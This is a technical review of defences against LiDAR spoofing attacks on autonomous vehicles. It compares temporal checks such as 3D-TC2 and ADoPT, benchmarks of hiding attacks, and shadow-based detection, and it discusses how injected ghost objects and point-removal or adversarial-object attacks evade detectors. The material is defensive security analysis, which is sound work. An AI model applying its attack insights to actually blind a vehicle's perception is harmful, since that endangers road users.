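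The results for cyclists also suggest that the choice of detector affects how many ghosts are caught. Given the same ghosts, 3D-TC2 caught 95.0% with PointPillars and 45.8% with SECOND. If SECOND often failed to report the ghost cyclist, the check had no box to examine, and the frame counted as a miss even though the vehicle would not have reacted to the ghost. Cho and colleagues put the general success rate of such ghosts at 96% to 97%, which would make this explanation unlikely, but they don't break the rate down by detector or type of object. The low figures may therefore understate how well 3D-TC2 handles ghosts that a vehicle would react to.

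### Following points instead of boxes

ADoPT works directly on the point cloud, without using the detector. It first estimates the scene flow, the distance and direction each point moved between consecutive frames. Because successive scans don't contain exactly the same points, ADoPT searches for the set of movements that best aligns one cloud with the other.

Simply moving each point towards its nearest neighbour in the next frame works badly when there is a ghost. The ghost's points have no true counterparts, so the search may drag points from a nearby real car towards them. This would tear the car apart and give the ghost a false history. Cho and colleagues therefore make the search minimise a sum of two terms:

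total error = α × mismatch between the two clouds + β × incoherence within clusters

The mismatch is the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other cloud, calculated in both directions. Incoherence measures how differently neighbouring points move, and α and β weight the two terms. If two points on the same car both move 1.4 m forwards, the incoherence is zero. If one of them also moves 3 m sideways, the squared difference is 9, a large penalty that favours solutions in which the car's points move together. When the researchers replaced this combined error with another standard measure, ADoPT caught 92.9% of ghost cyclists instead of 98.3%, and detection of ghost cars and pedestrians fell by less.

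ADoPT then uses the estimated flow to move the points from the past ten frames to their expected current positions. It overlays them on the new scan, tracks which points are old and which are new, and groups nearby points into clusters. A real car's cluster contains both old and new points, so ADoPT discards every cluster that contains old points. It raises an alarm if a large enough group of purely new points remains.

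Cho and colleagues also tried comparing whole point clouds, but a ghost of at most 200 points barely changes the average distance in a scan with tens of thousands of points. One standard distance measure averaged 0.11 for clean frames and 0.13 for frames with a ghost, and another averaged 0.47 for both. Their cluster-based score averaged 4.3 for clean frames and 35.3 for frames with a ghost, a large enough difference to set a useful threshold.

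The rule for discarding clusters keeps ADoPT from detecting real objects that vanish. If a real car suddenly vanishes, the old points that ADoPT carried forward form a cluster with no new points, and ADoPT discards that cluster too. Cho and colleagues did not test the check on hidden objects, and they name removal attacks as future work. 3D-TC2 has a similar limit because it starts from the boxes that the detector reports, and its developers acknowledge this limit.

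### How strong is the evidence?

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with 3D-TC2 and with CARLO, an earlier check that tests whether laser beams pass through an apparently solid object. They used dense ghosts of up to 200 points from data that the 3D-TC2 developers had prepared. They also inserted sparse ghost cars of up to 64 points into 355 other nuScenes frames. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm.

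| Frames | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
| Ghost car | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Ghost cyclist | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 98.3% |
| Ghost pedestrian | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 95.2% |
| Clean, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| Sparse ghost car | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 85.4% |

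In this test, CARLO raised an alarm almost as often in clean frames as in frames with dense ghosts, so outperforming it is weak evidence for ADoPT. 3D-TC2 is a better comparison. It caught slightly more of the dense ghost cars than ADoPT did, but raised more than four times as many false alarms. ADoPT's clearest advantage is with pedestrians, where both versions of 3D-TC2 did poorly.

The scoring also favors checks with many false alarms. It counts only whether a frame raised an alarm, so a check that misses the ghost but flags a real tree in the same frame still gets credit. 3D-TC2 with SECOND had an alarm rate of 47.5% for ghost pedestrians, compared with 19.6% in clean frames. ADoPT benefits much less, because it rarely raises an alarm when there is no ghost.

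ADoPT's own figures are probably optimistic for a different reason. Its headline results use separate clustering thresholds for dense and sparse ghosts, each chosen for the best balance between detections and false alarms. On a real vehicle, the type of ghost would not be known in advance, so the check would need one threshold that works for both, or would have to run twice and accept the false alarms from each run. The dense test is also small, with all its frames taken from the same ten scenes.

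ADoPT is also slow, taking 2.1 seconds to give a result on an NVIDIA RTX 2080, a graphics card from 2018. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h for a ghost obstacle would almost have stopped by then. Cho and colleagues could cut this to 0.7 seconds while keeping about 87% of the original accuracy, and newer hardware would presumably reduce the delay further. 3D-TC2's developers report that it processes 41 frames a second, faster than most sensors produce them.

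### How often would the alarm go off?

A false-alarm rate below 10% sounds low until it is applied to every frame:

false alarms per second = false-alarm rate × frames per second

At ten frames a second, a 10% false alarm rate means one false alarm a second. ADoPT's 4.5% rate in the dense test means one every 2.2 seconds, or about 1,600 an hour of driving, and its 9.3% rate in the sparse test means more than 3,300. At its dense-test rates, 3D-TC2 would raise about two a second. False alarms probably come in bursts, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, but that doesn't change the average. The nuScenes recordings come from cities, so the rate might be lower on an open motorway.

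Real attacks would be rare, so nearly every alarm would be false. If an attacker inserted ghosts into ten separate frames during that hour, ADoPT would probably catch nine or ten of them, but it would also raise about 1,600 false alarms. A vehicle that braked at every alarm would be undrivable. Ganiuly and colleagues simulated a milder response, in which the vehicle slowed down when detections became unstable, and even that lengthened journeys.

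A vehicle could ignore isolated alarms and respond only to three in a row. This would cut a 10% false alarm rate per frame to 0.1%, or one false response every 100 seconds, if errors in consecutive frames were independent. They are not, because whatever caused a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. Waiting for three alarms also means missing single-frame ghosts, the only kind in either test, because they are gone before the second alarm. Many trackers would never confirm such a ghost anyway, so the main value of catching one is early warning of a longer attack.

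### Why real objects also appear suddenly

Some false alarms come from errors in the scene flow or the forecast, but others are hard to avoid even with perfect predictions. For example, a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van, a car may leave a side street that a building had hidden from the sensor, or a distant cyclist who produced two or three points per scan may come close enough to form a cluster. None of them was detected as an object in earlier scans, and the vehicle may need to react to each immediately.

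Cho and colleagues use earlier frames partly to tell such objects from ghosts. This can work for a cyclist who passes behind a lorry and reappears, if the check still uses frames that show the cyclist, but not for someone the sensor has never recorded. ADoPT's accuracy was almost the same with 2 past frames as with 15, and declined with more than 15, so using more frames does not seem to solve the problem. Cho and colleagues also say occlusion can cause errors in the flow estimate, which lead to false alarms.

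Rain may weaken these checks further, because drops and wet surfaces scatter or deflect the laser light and change how many points an object produces. In *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, Capraru, Lupu and colleagues give the example of an object 13 m away that produces about 100 points in rain of 10 mm an hour and 50 in rain of 40 mm an hour. They argue that a defender must either loosen the thresholds of checks such as 3D-TC2 and ADoPT, which lets ghosts through, or accept more false alarms when real points drop out.

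They also point out that the rainfall rate can rise from 2 to 12 mm an hour in less than 30 seconds. This is a weaker argument against these two checks, because they look back only about a second. In that time, the rate would rise by an average of about a third of a millimetre an hour, too little to change the number of points much. Random dropouts from one scan to the next are a more plausible source of false alarms.

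### Ghosts that last longer than one frame

A ghost that lasts more than one frame is harder for both checks to detect. In the second frame, ADoPT carries forward the ghost's points from the first, finds that they match the new ones and treats the cluster as genuine. 3D-TC2's motion model can likewise begin to include the ghost in its forecast. The 3D-TC2 paper leaves attacks lasting several frames to future work.

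Such attacks are a realistic concern. The ghosts in the *ATLAS* benchmark last for 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because existing equipment can sustain an attack for several seconds. The ghosts' motion is continuous after the first frame because they either stay at a fixed place on the road, like a parked car, or keep a constant distance from the vehicle, like a car travelling at the same speed.

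Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the points of every ghost that ADoPT catches, before they are stored for comparison with later frames. The ghost would then look new in each frame and be flagged every time. They did not test this, and it works only until the check first misses the ghost, because the ghost's points are then stored and later frames can match them. At the published detection rates, if misses were independent, ADoPT would catch a dense ghost car in all 32 frames about 40% of the time and a ghost pedestrian about 21% of the time.

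Deletion also makes a false alarm more dangerous. Suppose a real pedestrian has just stepped into view and the check mistakes them for a ghost. If the software deletes the pedestrian's points from both the current scan and the stored past scans, the pedestrian will look new again in the next frame, and the check may delete those points too. This could hide the pedestrian for as long as the error lasts. An alarm that leaves the point cloud intact does not carry this risk.

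### Other uses of the same idea

Researchers have applied temporal consistency to much more than ghost objects in LiDAR. Cho and colleagues describe AdvIT, which predicts how each pixel in a video should move and looks for frames that don't fit. They also describe PercepGuard, which tests whether an object's movement fits its label and can raise an alarm when something labeled "person" moves like a car. PercepGuard needs a track to examine, and an object missing from the detector's output doesn't provide one.

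More recent papers make broader claims for temporal consistency checks. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses consistency across space and time to detect sensor spoofing in real time, and presents this as protection for autonomous systems in general. *Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls the approach "A Universal Defense" in its subtitle. The tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT support a much narrower claim, that a temporal check can catch many ghosts in the first frame where they appear.

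In *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) counter attacks that hide vehicles by using a generative model to find and remove the points that adversarial objects add. The detector can then recognise the vehicle again. This method restores the detector's input, whereas 3D-TC2 and ADoPT only check whether something new belongs in the scene.

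One experiment in the *ATLAS* benchmark applies temporal memory to removed objects. Zhang and colleagues added a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking to PHiM, a detector that processes each scan sector by sector as the data arrives. The module keeps an estimate of which parts of the scene are occupied and compares each new scan with it before the detector proposes any boxes. This can help the detector recover an object whose points are missing, but the module does not raise an alarm.

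The module reduced the attack's success rate only slightly, from 86.8% to 82.3% with the widest removal sector and from 95.0% to 93.0% with the narrowest. In the 20-degree setting, where the simulated attack deletes every point in the sector, the rate stayed at 99.9%. The module also made the detector easier to fool with ghosts in five of the six settings, by up to 5.7 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that memory can help recover missing geometry. However, the memory module also raised the detector's mean average precision on clean scans from 49.0 to 54.3, so the attack may have succeeded less often partly because the detector was better overall. The test conditions also favoured memory, since each attack followed 32 clean frames (about three seconds) in which the target would usually have been visible. Even so, the detector missed the target in more than four out of five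 attacked frames.

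## Why can an object hidden in every frame pass a temporal check?

In *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, You, Hau and Demetriou (2021) expected their check, 3D-TC2, to notice a hiding attack that disrupts an object abruptly. But they wrote that it would fail if the hidden object was temporally consistent, such as an adversarial object that is already on the road as the vehicle approaches. They tested neither case and left hiding attacks to future work.

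The limit comes from what the check compares, so it applies to any check built the same way.

### Four combinations of prediction and detection

For each place on the road, a temporal check uses whether earlier frames predict an object there and whether the detector reports one now, which gives four possible cases.

| Earlier frames predict an object | Detector reports an object now | Result | Possible causes |
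|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Match | A real object that the detector keeps finding, or a ghost that has already lasted several frames |
| No | Yes | Mismatch | A new ghost, or a real object that has just come into view |
| Yes | No | Mismatch | A real object that an attacker has suddenly hidden, or one that has passed behind a lorry |
| No | No | Match | An empty road, or a real object that the detector has never reported |

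The check fails in the last row because an obstacle that the detector has never reported gives it the same two inputs as an empty road. Any rule based on those inputs must treat the two cases alike, so a rule that raises an alarm for the obstacle will also raise one for every empty stretch of road. A better motion model doesn't help, because even a perfect one would predict an empty road from a history without the obstacle.

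*BeyondSight* (2026), a paper on end-to-end driving, contains a formal version of the same limit. It defines object permanence as a rule about what the vehicle must remember:

not observed now, but observed earlier → the system must still represent the object

If an attacker has removed an obstacle's points ever since it came into range, the vehicle has never observed it, and the rule doesn't apply. The rule covers only gaps in observation, so it doesn't apply to an adversarial object either. *BeyondSight* counts an object as observed if the sensors record at least one LiDAR or radar return from it. An adversarial object produces returns, so it counts as observed in every frame even if the detector never reports it.

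### Would 3D-TC2 catch a sudden disappearance?

You et al. expected their temporal check to catch hidden objects, but the prototype they describe probably wouldn't. This is an inference from the design, since they didn't test this case. The prototype examines only the boxes that the detector reports, so it has nothing to examine when a car vanishes from the detector's output. Catching the disappearance would require a second pass that starts from the forecast and looks for groups of "vehicle" cells that no box covers.

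The published detection rates also depend on boxes. SECOND reported only 158 of the 362 ghost pedestrians, and You and colleagues calculated the check's 47.5% detection rate from those 158. For cyclists, the rate was equally low because the check itself failed, since SECOND reported 343 of the 362 ghosts. You and colleagues attribute this failure to the motion model, which classified only about 19% of cyclists correctly.

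A reversed check would also raise false alarms. Real objects often disappear from the detector's output because something blocks the view, they move out of range, or the detector misses them. The software could test for occlusion by looking for nearer points along the same line of sight, but an ordinary missed detection would look just like an attack.

The prototype's motion model, MotionNet, might also help because it forecasts from raw points in past scans and doesn't use the detector's boxes. Wu, Chen and Metaxas (2020) designed MotionNet to label every occupied cell of a top-down map, and suggest using it as a backup to a detector that outputs boxes. In one of their examples, a detector missed a person in a wheelchair, a kind of object absent from its training data, while MotionNet detected the person and forecast their movement. They give three possible reasons: small cells contain local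 patterns that many kinds of object share, a box detector may discard uncertain candidates, and movement over several scans is a clue that something is there.

MotionNet might therefore register an adversarial object that the detector misses, as long as the object's points remain in the scan. A reversed check would then find "vehicle" cells without a box, even if the object had been on the road throughout. This is also an inference, and the mismatch would show only that two models produced different outputs for the same scene, not that anything had changed over time. Running a second detector on a single scan could produce the same mismatch.

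It is unknown how often the two models would disagree in this useful way. In clean frames, cells with the right label filled 81% to 86% of the area of vehicle boxes, 53% to 58% of pedestrian boxes and 1% to 10% of cyclist boxes. A reversed check would thus be almost unable to detect a hidden cyclist. These figures cover only objects that the detector had already reported, so they don't show how often MotionNet finds an object the detector misses or marks a vehicle where there is none. MotionNet is also a neural network, so an attacker might be able to fool it too.

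ADoPT also uses raw points, but it would pass a stationary adversarial object because the object's points are genuine and appear where the earlier scans predict them. The error is in the detector, which ADoPT doesn't examine.

If an attacker deletes the obstacle's points from every scan, including the first, neither MotionNet nor ADoPT has any of them to compare across scans.

### Sudden, intermittent and stable hiding

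Even a sudden disappearance creates a mismatch only while the object is still in the check's scan history. MotionNet uses 20 past scans by default, which is about a second of the nuScenes recordings. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 14 m in that time. Once an obstacle has been missing for longer than that, every scan in the history shows an empty road, and so does the forecast. If the software hasn't responded to the alarm or stored it by then, the check can no longer distinguish the obstacle from one that was never detected.

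A temporal check has more chances to detect an attack that hides the obstacle only intermittently. The adaptive laser attack by Sato and colleagues fails in some scans, which then show the obstacle normally. The removal attack by Cao and colleagues sometimes leaves part of the obstacle in the scan when the sensor is moving.

Flickering detections aren't a reliable sign of attack, however. The detector that Sato and colleagues used with the AT128 sensor often missed the pedestrian even without interference, so an alarm triggered by flicker would also have gone off when the vehicle approached the pedestrian without an attack.

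A temporal check may also flag a hidden obstacle as fake when it reappears. Suppose laser interference has removed a car's points for two seconds and then fails for one scan. The car's points suddenly appear where recent scans show an empty road, as a ghost's would, so ADoPT would probably flag the real car as fake. The alarm is still useful if the vehicle treats it as a warning that something is wrong with the LiDAR data, but if the software deletes the flagged points, it hides the car again. No published test of ADoPT or 3D-TC2 covers this situation.

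Laser removal doesn't always make an object flicker in and out of the detector's output. In the 60 km/h tests, ordinary flooding hid the pedestrian from the Livox detector in all but about one of roughly 120 scans, recorded over four runs between 70 and 20 m. The interference had begun before that stretch, so in most runs the detector may not have reported the pedestrian at all until the car was within 20 m. Sato and colleagues also regard the scans that the adaptive attack misses as an engineering problem that an attacker could reduce, so a defence that depends on those misses may stop working.

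An attacker who places an object has no beam to aim or synchronise. The best evidence that such an object can stay hidden comes from *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which You and colleagues cite when they state the limit of their check. Cao, Wang and colleagues used full knowledge of Apollo's camera and LiDAR detectors to design objects that both would miss. In a road test of the LiDAR part, they drove around a printed object and recorded it from the front and the left. Apollo's detector found it in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain object of the same size. This agrees with the 2019 road test by Cao and colleagues, in which Apollo never detected their printed object.

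The 2021 study also simulated 100 runs in which Apollo drove at 30 km/h towards an adversarial object in its lane. Both detectors missed the object in every frame, and the vehicle hit it every time, but it always stopped for the unaltered version. The runs took place on one road and differed only slightly, through randomness in the simulator and delays between programs, so they are closer to one test repeated 100 times than to 100 different tests. They do reproduce the situation that You and colleagues described. However, no temporal check was running, so we can only infer from how such checks work that one would have failed.

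High success rates on separate frames are weaker evidence of stable hiding. On recorded drives, Cao and colleagues reported average success above 95% at distances from 5 to 35 m, counting only cases where both the camera and the LiDAR missed the object. A vehicle at 50 km/h records about 21 scans over those 30 m. If the detector had an independent 5% chance of finding the object in each one, the object would stay hidden in all of them on only about a third of approaches:

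0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

Consecutive scans are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Where the detector fails also matters. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (2023) models adversarial objects as undetectable only within a certain range of distances and angles. Outside that range, the detector may find the object early enough for the vehicle to respond. For example, the detector found the car in some frames of a simulated approach with the roof-mounted designs that Zhu and colleagues tested. A placed object can therefore keep an obstacle hidden from frame to frame, but this is far from guaranteed.

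### How well do detectors with memory cope?

A detector that uses earlier scans might resist hiding attacks better than a separate check, because it can use those scans to find the object, while the check can only raise an alarm. The *ATLAS* benchmark, published in June 2026, is the broadest test of this. Zhang and colleagues took 195 drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo's public recordings and alternated 32 clean scans with 32 scans under attack. In each attack window, they targeted one vehicle and tracked it with the removal attack as it moved. The table shows how often each detector missed the target.

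| Detector | Scans used | 10° sector | 20° sector | 40° sector | 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 77% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 85% | 100% | 95% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 84% | 100% | 93% | 71% |
| PHiM | 1 | 87% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 84% | 100% | 93% | 68% |
| CenterPoint, four-frame | 4 | 75% | 94% | 84% | 59% |
| MSF, four-frame | 4 | 73% | 100% | 83% | 53% |
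| MSF, eight-frame | 8 | 72% | 99% | 82% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 68% | 99% | 79% | 50% |
| *Points deleted within the sector* | | *97%* | *100%* | *98%* | *90%* |

The attack can be weaker when it covers a wider sector. Zhang and colleagues took the removal rates from the tests of the adaptive laser attack by Sato and colleagues, which leaves more points in place when the sector is wide. Between the 40-degree and 60-degree settings, the share of deleted points fell from 98% to 90%, and the additional surviving points reduced PTT's miss rate from 79% to 50%.

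Past frames helped most where some LiDAR points survived. In the widest sector, PTT missed the target 27 percentage points less often than single-frame CenterPoint. In the 20-degree sector, where the simulation deleted every point, the difference was only about one percentage point, even though PTT had up to 32 frames of history. All nine detectors missed the target at least 94% of the time in that sector.

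Much of this comes from how these detectors use earlier frames. MSF and PTT both get candidate boxes from the four-frame version of CenterPoint. MSF refines the current frame's candidates by tracing them back through earlier scans, so it cannot trace an object that has no current candidate. PTT combines the points of the current scan with stored candidates from earlier frames. Both designs bring in memory after a first stage has decided what might be an object. Zhang and colleagues write that this effectively gives the present frame "full trust".

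The changes at the start and end of an attack support that explanation. The four-frame CenterPoint missed about half the targets when only its newest scan was under attack, and found most of them again once that scan was clean. PTT recovered just as quickly. In the 40-degree setting, its miss rate fell from about 85% to 10% with the first clean scan, although 31 of its 32 sets of stored candidates still came from the attack. One attacked scan can therefore outweigh several clean ones, but the detector can also find the obstacle again as soon as the attacker fails to disturb a scan.

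Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this by bringing memory in earlier, with Latent Occupancy Tracking, the module that lowered PHiM's miss rate by less than five percentage points. The module first scores how likely each small cube of space is to be occupied, then flattens the scores into a top-down map divided into sectors. From stored maps it forecasts the next one, and it averages the forecast with the current observation:

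final map = 0.5 × current map + 0.5 × forecast map

It then discards cubes with low confidence and passes the rest to the detector.

The small gain is unsurprising for two reasons. First, the last step, as described, can only remove data, and a sector without points contains no cubes to keep, which is consistent with the lack of improvement in the 20-degree setting. Second, Zhang and colleagues trained the module to forecast from neighbouring sectors of the same scan, not from successive scans. It learned how one part of a scene continues into the next, so the experiment is weaker evidence about memory over time than the module's name suggests. A module that stored a car from two seconds earlier and inserted it into the current scene might do better, but they did not test one.

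The miss rates in the table can overstate the danger because they include cars that the detector found but placed badly, and a planner would often still brake for those. They can also understate it because the measure sets no minimum confidence. For most sector widths, fewer than 20% of the boxes that survived an attack scored above 0.7, and driving software with a strict threshold would discard some of them.

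The more important limit for stable hiding is that the benchmark doesn't isolate objects hidden from first sight, because the clean scans before each attack usually give the detector time to find the target. This matters little for a four-frame detector, whose history soon contains only attacked scans if the simulated laser works every time. PTT's history is as long as the whole window, so it keeps some clean information until the final scan. In the 40-degree setting, PTT missed the target in 79% of cases over the whole window and about 85% at the end. An obstacle hidden from the start might therefore reduce PTT's advantage, although the difference is small and the benchmark can't confirm the reason.

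### Could a map reveal the object?

A map made on earlier drives provides a history that doesn't depend on when the current attack began. If a spot was empty on those drives and the sensor now records points there, something has changed, even if the detector doesn't recognise an object.

*Learning to Detect Mobile Objects from LiDAR Scans Without Labels* (2022) gives a way to measure this. For each point, the method counts how many points other drives along the same road recorded nearby. It divides each drive's count by the total, which gives a share for every drive, and calculates how evenly the shares are spread:

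persistence = entropy of the shares / log(number of drives)

The result lies between 0 and 1. With four drives, a wall that contributes 50 nearby points to each has a persistence of 1. The points on a parked car have a persistence of 0 if the car was there on only one drive, and 0.5 if it was there on two. The method is meant for training detectors without human labels, so the paper contains no evidence about attacks. In principle, though, an adversarial object on a normally empty lane would score close to 0 and stand out. Its unusual shape wouldn't matter, because the score depends only on whether points are present.

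The comparison would be harder if the attacker had deleted the obstacle's points, because there would be no new points to score. The software would instead have to detect that the road surface or a wall recorded on earlier drives was missing from the current scan. A passing lorry also blocks the view of mapped surfaces, but it leaves its own points in front of them. The 2022 method doesn't test for missing surfaces.

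*Hindsight is 20/20* (2022) combines scans from past drives into dense point clouds at regular intervals along the road, using only the most recent trips to keep the data current. This can help a detector tell a distant bush from a car, because an earlier trip recorded the bush from close by. The fleet must have driven the road before, and each trip needs an accurate position to line up the scans.

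Both requirements limit the protection. On a new road, the vehicle has no earlier recording to compare against. Roadworks and parked cars create many harmless differences, and an error in the vehicle's estimated position can make the whole scene appear to have moved. If an attacker leaves an object in place for several days, it might also become part of the recorded background. Neither 2022 paper tested a hiding attack.

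### Would a longer memory help?

If an object suddenly disappears for longer than the check's history, a longer memory can close the gap. A vehicle that detected a car at 80 m and lost it at 60 m could keep a record of the car for the rest of the approach, about four seconds at 50 km/h, instead of dropping it after one second. The vehicle could also combine rare sightings of an intermittently hidden obstacle that are too far apart for an ordinary tracker to connect.

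A temporal check relies on an earlier observation of the obstacle. If the detector has never reported the obstacle, a minute of its output contains no more evidence of it than a second does. The definition in *BeyondSight* also assumes that an earlier observation exists.

The drawback is that the vehicle will keep tracking things that are no longer there. A car that turned off the road while a lorry blocked the view may stay on the list and make the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Predictions also become less accurate with time, so the area where a hidden car might be keeps growing. In tests by Cho and colleagues, ADoPT's accuracy also fell with long histories, although those tests involved ghosts rather than hidden objects. The evidence from *ATLAS* on removal is discouraging for detectors that add memory late, but it doesn't rule out a tracker designed to keep hidden objects for several seconds.

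### Treating missing data as a warning

The software could also stop treating missing points as proof that the road is clear. A LiDAR scan normally contains returns from the ground in every horizontal direction, so if a whole sector is empty, the software can treat it as unknown and slow the vehicle. This check doesn't use earlier frames, so it works equally well in the first attacked frame and in later ones.

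Cao and colleagues tested the first half of this idea in *You Can't See Me* by sorting the points in each scan by horizontal direction and raising an alarm if any gap was wider than one degree. The test flagged all 3,000 KITTI scenes from which they had deleted a sector between 1 and 22 degrees wide. It also flagged all 611 scans recorded during real laser attacks and none of the 75 recorded without an attack. On unaltered KITTI scenes, it was correct 99.98% of the time and took about 8 milliseconds per scan.

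At ten scans a second, an error rate of 0.02% means about seven false alarms an hour. ADoPT would raise roughly 1,600, more than 200 times as many, although the two tests were designed for different attacks and evaluated on different recordings. The estimate is rough because 0.02% of the 7,480 clean scenes is only one or two scenes. The KITTI results are also weak evidence for performance in heavy rain or on wet roads, where the ground may return less light to the sensor.

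The test covers only attacks that leave a gap with no points in it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect the Object Removal Attack, which moves points farther away along the same directions and so leaves no direction empty. The test may also miss flooding, which scatters false points across the sector. Sato and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a separate test for that noise based on entropy, a measure of how disordered the points are.

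Neither group tested what the vehicle should do after the alarm, either. Sato and colleagues think slowing down would probably help, since drivers are given the same advice when they are unsure what is ahead, but they call suitable recovery an open problem that depends heavily on the situation. A vehicle that stops for every gap could be hit from behind, and anyone able to create a gap could stop traffic. The closest available evidence is the slowdown that Ganiuly and colleagues simulated. It reduced collisions but made journeys longer, and it was triggered by unstable detections, which a steadily hidden obstacle doesn't produce.

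An adversarial object leaves no gap in the LiDAR data because the sensor measures it correctly. But the object still blocks the laser, so *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes looking for the LiDAR shadow behind it.

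## Can a single LiDAR scan reveal an object the detector missed?

A check that uses only the current scan can work only if that scan contains some physical trace of the obstacle. With an adversarial object, the sensor records both the object's points and the shadow behind it. Laser interference can delete the points, but this leaves an empty or noisy region that an ordinary road would rarely produce.

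### Grouping the points that remain

Software can find an obstacle without recognising it. One method, Euclidean clustering, removes the ground points and then groups the remaining points that lie within a set distance of one another. A neural detector may give a car a low score because of the cargo on its roof, but the car's points are still close together and above the road, so they form a cluster.

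Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* for version 2.0.0 describes clustering as a supplement that runs by default alongside a neural detector. The software removes the ground and any points that match a stored map, then clusters the rest. It passes only the clusters that lie on a lane to the tracker. A cluster can start a track by itself, so the vehicle can keep track of an obstacle that the neural detector has never reported. The tracker does not rely on the cluster's size or heading, which makes sense because a cluster covers only the side of the obstacle that faces the sensor.

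Autoware's *label based euclidean cluster* documents a variant of Euclidean clustering for points that another network has already labelled. If the points arrive without labels, the program clusters them all as "unknown", using only their positions. It doesn't link clusters over time, so earlier scans don't affect whether an obstacle forms a cluster.

Autoware also sends the planner the obstacle points and a grid map that marks blind spots, where the sensor has no information and something could emerge. A planner that uses this data could brake for an obstacle missing from every list of objects. But the map depends on the scan, and in the mirror test by Yahia and colleagues, it marked the hidden cone's position as free.

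Clustering also picks up things that need no response, such as spray. One of Autoware's camera-assisted setups includes a filter for clusters caused by raindrops. Processing time grows with the number of points, so the design document advises developers to leave clustering out when time is critical or to limit it to a narrow range, though the default settings don't limit it.

There is little evidence on how well clustering works against adversarial objects, and clustering did not prevent the low-speed crash that Sato and colleagues caused with laser interference.

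### Why checks for ghosts miss hidden objects

Cho and colleagues compared their temporal check with CARLO, a single-scan check from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020). CARLO relies on the fact that a laser beam can't pass through a solid car. The space along each beam must be empty until the beam hits a surface, and the sensor can't see anything beyond that surface. A box around a real car should therefore contain mostly unseen space, while a box around a nonexistent "ghost" car contains a lot of space that beams have crossed.

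CARLO also counts how many points lie behind the box:

penetration ratio = points behind the box / all points in the wedge of space containing the box

Suppose the wedge contains 300 points on a real car and 15 behind it, recorded through the windows. The ratio of points behind the car to all points in the wedge is 15/315, or about 0.05. If the car is instead a ghost made of 20 false points, and the road and buildings behind it still produce 380, the ratio is 380/400, or 0.95.

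*Shadow-Catcher* (2020) examines the space behind each detected object. It traces lines from the sensor past the object's bounding box to find where the shadow should fall, then checks that region for points. A solid car's shadow should contain almost none. If the region contains too many, a classifier decides whether the object is a ghost or a real object whose shadow someone has filled with false points.

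Both checks start from a box the detector has reported, so neither can test for a hidden object, which has no box. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, who helped develop Shadow-Catcher, call it "blind to an object hiding adversary" in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. Supplying the missing box would not fully solve the problem. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* points out that tests of point density become less informative when an attack changes only small parts of an object.

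Cao and colleagues tested CARLO against their Physical Removal Attack on edited KITTI scans. When the attack removed every point on the obstacle, it succeeded every time. When some points remained, CARLO made the attack easier. On average, the sector an attacker had to clear was 19% narrower for a pedestrian and 9% narrower for a vehicle than with PointPillars alone. PointPillars could sometimes still recognise the obstacle from the few remaining points, but CARLO classified that detection as a ghost and removed it.

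### Tracing a shadow back to its object

A search for hidden objects can start from the shadow, which is often much larger than the object. On a flat road, simple geometry gives the point where the shadow ends:

distance to end of shadow = distance to object × sensor height / (sensor height − object height)

With the sensor 1.73 m above the road, a traffic cone 0.7 m high and 10 m away casts a shadow about 6.8 m long. A car 1.5 m high at the same distance casts one about 65 m long. The shadow of anything taller than the sensor continues for as long as the road stays flat.

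The method Hau, Demetriou and Lupu proposed in 2022 examines an area 10 m wide and 30 m long in front of the vehicle. It takes a thin layer of the point cloud at ground level, divides it into cells 30 cm wide and marks the cells that contain no points. Neighbouring empty cells form a shadow. From each empty cell, the method traces a narrow wedge back to the sensor and collects the points inside it, because whatever blocked the laser must lie between the cell and the sensor.

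Some of those points fall inside the box of a detected object, which explains the shadow. The software clusters the remaining points and treats each cluster as an obstacle that the detector hasn't reported. Tracing each cell separately also helps in crowded scenes. If a detected car and an undetected one stand side by side, their shadows may merge into one empty area, but the lines from the left and right halves of that area lead back to different cars.

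Hau, Demetriou and Lupu ran the method on 7,480 KITTI scenes with 10,426 labelled objects in the examined area. It matched 10,259 of the objects (98.4%) to shadows. The unmatched objects were near the edge of the area, and their shadows fell outside it.

They also report a false positive rate of 11.9%, where a false positive is a detected obstacle that matched no labelled object. They attribute these to common roadside objects such as road dividers and traffic lights. In one example scene, the method found the only car ahead, along with a divider and a traffic light post. The divider and post are solid objects that a vehicle should not hit, so detecting them is not in itself a mistake. But if the method were used as an alarm for hidden objects, ordinary street furniture would set it off unless a map or another program accounted for it.

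The 98.4% figure comes from emulated attacks, so it is not a detection rate for real ones. Hau, Demetriou and Lupu emulated hiding by deleting an object's label and leaving the scan unchanged. This is a reasonable substitute for an adversarial object, whose points and shadow stay in the scan. It is less convincing for the Object Removal Attack, because it assumes that the displaced points move only a short distance and leave the shadow clear. They did not test an attacker who also alters the shadow, and leave that to future work.

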